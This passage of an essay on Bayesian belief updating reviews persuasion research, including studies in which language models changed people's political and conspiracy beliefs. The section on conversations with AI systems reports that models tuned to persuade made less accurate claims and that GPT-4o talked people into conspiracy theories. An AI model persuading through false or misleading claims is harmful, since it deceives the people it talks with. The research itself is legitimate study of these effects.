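The pair of conflicting studies can also show where biased assimilation becomes an error. The referee from the earlier example is 90% sure of a theory and thinks any new study has an even chance of being sound. For her, a supporting result has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, and a contrary one has 0.3/0.7. These ratios already allow for the possibility that the study is unsound, and they multiply to 1. She may fairly conclude that the contrary study is probably the unsound one, but after one result of each kind she should still be 90% sure of the theory.

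Now suppose she first judges the studies by their results, lowering her opinion of the contrary one to 26% and raising her opinion of the supporting one to 62%, and then uses those opinions to decide how much each study should move her. The ratios become about 0.65 and 3.0, their product is 1.9, and she ends up about 95% sure. An opponent who began 10% sure and did the same would end up at about 5%. The mixed evidence has moved them further apart because each counted a prior belief twice, once to grade the studies and again to combine them.

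This calculation assumes that both readers know the same things about how such studies go wrong. If one has good independent reason to distrust comparisons between neighbouring states, the two readers' likelihood ratios can legitimately differ, and the same evidence can move their beliefs further apart even if both are Bayesians.

### Moving together and staying apart

Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that the death penalty result is typical. He finds that when people read facts or arguments, groups that disagree tend to move in the same direction and by about the same amount. The change is usually small, around five percentage points for something like an opinion piece or a short advertisement.

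In one experiment, Coppock and his colleagues had some people read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax, meaning one rate for nearly everyone, while others read nothing. Both groups then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. The researchers ran the experiment with 860 online workers and with 518 policy professionals, such as political staff, journalists and lawyers.

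| Rise in support after reading the article | Online workers | Policy professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 1.13 | 0.52 |
| Democrats | 0.54 | 0.29 |

Every group moved towards the senator's view on average, though the change among Democratic professionals was small enough to be chance. The movement was only roughly parallel. Among the online workers, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, a difference unlikely to be chance, and the parties ended up further apart on the flat tax than before, although both had moved towards it. The professionals, who work on policy, moved about half as far as the online workers. They may have heard the arguments already, which would also explain why the researchers in Vivalt and Coville's study moved less than the public.

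Two groups can update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree for a long time. Suppose one group is 80% sure of a claim, the other is 20% sure, and both read the same independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour. After two studies, the first group should be about 94% sure and the second 50% sure.

| Studies read | First group | Second group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
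| 0 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 1 | 89% | 33% | 56 |
| 3 | 97% | 67% | 30 |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 10 |

If a researcher showed both groups a single study, the gap between them would barely narrow. The researcher might think the evidence had failed, even though neither group had made a mistake. The first group's confidence, measured in odds, stays 16 times the second's throughout. The gap in percentage points closes only because enough evidence makes both groups nearly certain.

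On contested questions, few people read five studies in a row that agree. The next study often supports the other side and moves both groups back to where they were, and each group also tends to hear more of its own side's arguments. The table also assumes fairly strong evidence. Someone who goes from 50% to 55% after reading an article has treated it as having a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. It would take about four such articles to have the same effect as one of the studies above.

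### Telling people what scientists agree on

One might expect a large effect from telling people that nearly all climate scientists believe humans are warming the planet, since that one sentence condenses thousands of studies. Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022) pooled 43 experiments on messages about scientific consensus in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*. Most were about climate change or genetically modified food.

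The messages raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but moved their own beliefs about the facts by only 0.12. A randomly chosen person who had read a message would give a higher estimate of agreement than one who had not about 65% of the time, but would hold the more scientific belief only about 53% of the time. Part of the larger effect may be reading comprehension, since the messages include a figure that the researchers then ask for.

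*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) measured how 10,527 people responded to messages about that consensus. Their estimates of scientific agreement rose by 0.47 standard deviations, while their belief in climate change rose by 0.06 to 0.10. Worry hardly changed, and the messages did not directly increase support for public action. A second version, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, did no better. The messages worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less or leaned to the right, probably because they started with lower estimates of scientific agreement.

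These samples came from online panels, and most participants read one short message once. But messages with more content also have modest effects. The Climate Advocacy Lab, which shares research with campaigners, describes an analysis of dozens of American experiments in which climate messages moved opinion, but only slightly on average.

### Conversations with AI systems

An article or message gives everyone the same reasons, whether or not they address why a particular person holds a belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used an AI system to avoid this problem in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain their evidence for it and rate their confidence in it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation. A comparison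 group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and about a quarter of the believers no longer thought it more likely true than not. The drop was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

Someone whose belief in a theory falls from 80% to 64% has treated the conversation as 2.25 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. That is a modest update after a point-by-point answer to one's own evidence, so the participants probably still moved too little. But they moved much further than Coppock's readers usually do, and the effect lasted much longer.

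In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers tried to find out what made the AI persuasive by changing its instructions in several ways. Most changes made little difference, but most of the effect disappeared when they told it not to use facts or evidence. In a related study that year, Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations worked about equally well either way. People seem to have responded much more to the content of what they read than to the idea of an impartial machine.

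Researchers disagree about how much it helps to tailor arguments to a person's background. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When the AI had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human.

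*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a far larger study, found that personal details mattered much less. It covered 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Personalisation added less than one percentage point. Conversations packed with information were the most persuasive.

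They also checked the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect on opinion remained. These changes faded more than those in the conspiracy study, perhaps because people can encounter new arguments about a political issue every day.

A claim from a source that is right 99% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 99, compared with only 2.3 for a source that is right 70% of the time. If people had known that a model had become less reliable, they should therefore have given each of its claims much less weight. They did not know, and their views shifted more because the model gave them more claims.

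Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI dialogues on voters in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. An AI arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were larger, at about 10 points. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

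In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. They asked 2,724 Americans to discuss one they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which argued either for the theory or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and people preferred the version that argued for the theory. A further conversation correcting the false claims reversed the effect. The model was also much worse at spreading conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate information, which suggests that the truth gives one side some advantage.

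Arguments can therefore change people's beliefs on contested subjects fairly easily, in either direction. This should reassure anyone worried about stubbornness, but someone who is persuaded as much by false claims as by true ones is not following the evidence well. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, which newer models have since surpassed.

### Why disagreement lasts

If people respond to evidence, something else must explain why millions of them disagree for decades. *How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy* (2025) models how people keep a belief that they know many others reject. They may think those others are ignorant or biased, regard the question as a matter of opinion, or expect bad consequences from changing their mind. Only some of these reasons are compatible with Bayes' rule.

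A reader who doubts a source has reason to be swayed less by its evidence. For example, someone who thinks that climate scientists depend on grants and follow each other would expect them to agree even if humans weren't causing the warming, so hearing that they agree should hardly change her mind.

Her small change of mind follows logically from her view of scientists. If she is making a mistake, it is in that view, which she can test by imagining that the same scientists had reached the conclusion she preferred. If she would have trusted them then, her distrust depends on what they found. Distrust should also respond to evidence, such as a long record of accurate predictions. When two sides distrust each other's whole way of arguing, as in the forecasters' dispute over the danger from AI, a single new fact will rarely lead them to agree.

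People can derive predictions from a theory only with the help of other assumptions, so when a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to blame one of those assumptions instead of the theory. By the 1830s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the orbit they had calculated using Newton's theory of gravity. Some suggested that an unknown planet was pulling it off course, and in 1846 observers found that planet, Neptune.

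Suppose an astronomer was 90% sure of Newton's theory and 60% sure that there were no more planets. If both were right, Uranus would be in its predicted place, and if either was wrong, there was an even chance that it would be out of place. When she finds it out of place, her confidence in Newton should fall to 78%, while her confidence that there are no more planets, which was weaker to begin with, should fall much further, to 13%.

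Martin's explanation that the flood had been called off, like the assumptions Kahneman and Treisman thought of after unwelcome results, could save the theory only if it had seemed plausible beforehand. A follower who was 95% sure of the prophecy, but thought even a genuine one had only a 1% chance of being called off, should have been only 16% sure once no flood came. Observers could also test the astronomers' assumption, because it implied where to point a telescope. A similar guess about an unseen planet near Mercury proved wrong, and Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's orbit without one.

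**Values.** In Guess and Coppock's experiment, opponents of the death penalty moved one point on whether it reduces crime, but only 0.2 points on whether they supported it. That isn't irrational if they think the state should never kill, because evidence about deterrence doesn't bear on that principle. Trump's supporters could likewise accept that he got a figure wrong and still prefer him to his opponent.

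If someone gives deterrence as their main reason for supporting executions, then accepts that executions don't deter crime but still supports them as strongly, deterrence was probably never the real reason. People also make the opposite mistake of treating a factual question as a matter of taste. For example, calling the safety of vaccines a personal opinion is a way to avoid looking at the evidence.

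In *New model for predicting belief change* (2022), Jonas Dalege and Tamara van der Does of the Santa Fe Institute estimate how much discomfort a person feels from holding conflicting beliefs about a scientific issue, and use this to predict whether evidence will change that person's mind. Under this model, somebody who doubts genetically modified food but generally trusts scientists should be easier to persuade than somebody whose doubts are consistent with their other beliefs.

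**Party cues.** Coppock leaves out messages about which group supports a policy, because these can move people in opposite directions. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, support usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats. This can be reasonable, because a voter who shares the party's aims but has not read the bill learns from the endorsement that the bill probably serves those aims, and an opponent learns the reverse. Using the same shortcut for facts is an error, since whether unemployment fell last year does not depend on anybody's aims.

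In Coppock's experiments, between a third and a half of the original effect remained after ten days, so an average shift of 5 points would shrink to about 2. In the one study where he also measured the effect after 30 days, it had not declined further.

A perfect Bayesian might forget an article but would keep the belief that came from it, so it looks like an error when the change in people's opinions fades. But people may have since met good arguments for the other side, or may have overstated the first change to be polite to the researcher. If the change fades mostly because people forget, someone who reads one good article a year will end each year with roughly the views they started with.

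Charles Laughead had lost his job as a doctor for promoting Martin's teachings. While the group was waiting for the saucers, he told Riecken that he had given up just about everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken had prompted the speech by asking for help with his own doubts, so it is poor evidence of how Laughead would have behaved without that prompting. But someone in his position has a reason not to admit a mistake, as does anyone whose friends, family or income depend on an opinion.

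Bayes' rule has no term for the consequences of being wrong. Serious consequences can make it sensible to keep quiet, or to demand more certainty before leaving a church or political party, but they are no reason to be more confident that the belief is true. Observers can easily mistake this caution for confidence, since someone whose confidence has privately fallen from 95% to 60% may go on saying the same things in public.
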